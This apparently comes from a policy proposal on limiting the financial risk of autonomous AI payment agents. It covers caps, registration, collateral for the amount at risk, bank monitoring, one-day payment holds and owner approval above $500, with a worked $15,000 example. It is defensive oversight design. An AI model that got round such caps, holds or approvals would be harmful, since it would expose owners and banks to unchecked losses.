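A good test result can reduce the premium and the number of approvals, but it should never remove a cap. An agent without an accountable owner should get access to payments only if it is registered and has posted the full amount at risk in advance. A bank or other institution would also have to monitor it, because otherwise nobody would know how large that amount is.

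The payments agent has $15,000 at risk, which puts it in the middle row. Bank transfers are hard to recover, so the bank should hold each payment for a day. The delay halves the possible loss from payments to $5,000. Another $5,000 in possible new debts brings the total at risk to $10,000, so the software company would have to provide that amount in collateral or insurance. If it also supplies a current test report, the owner needs to approve only the payments above $500.
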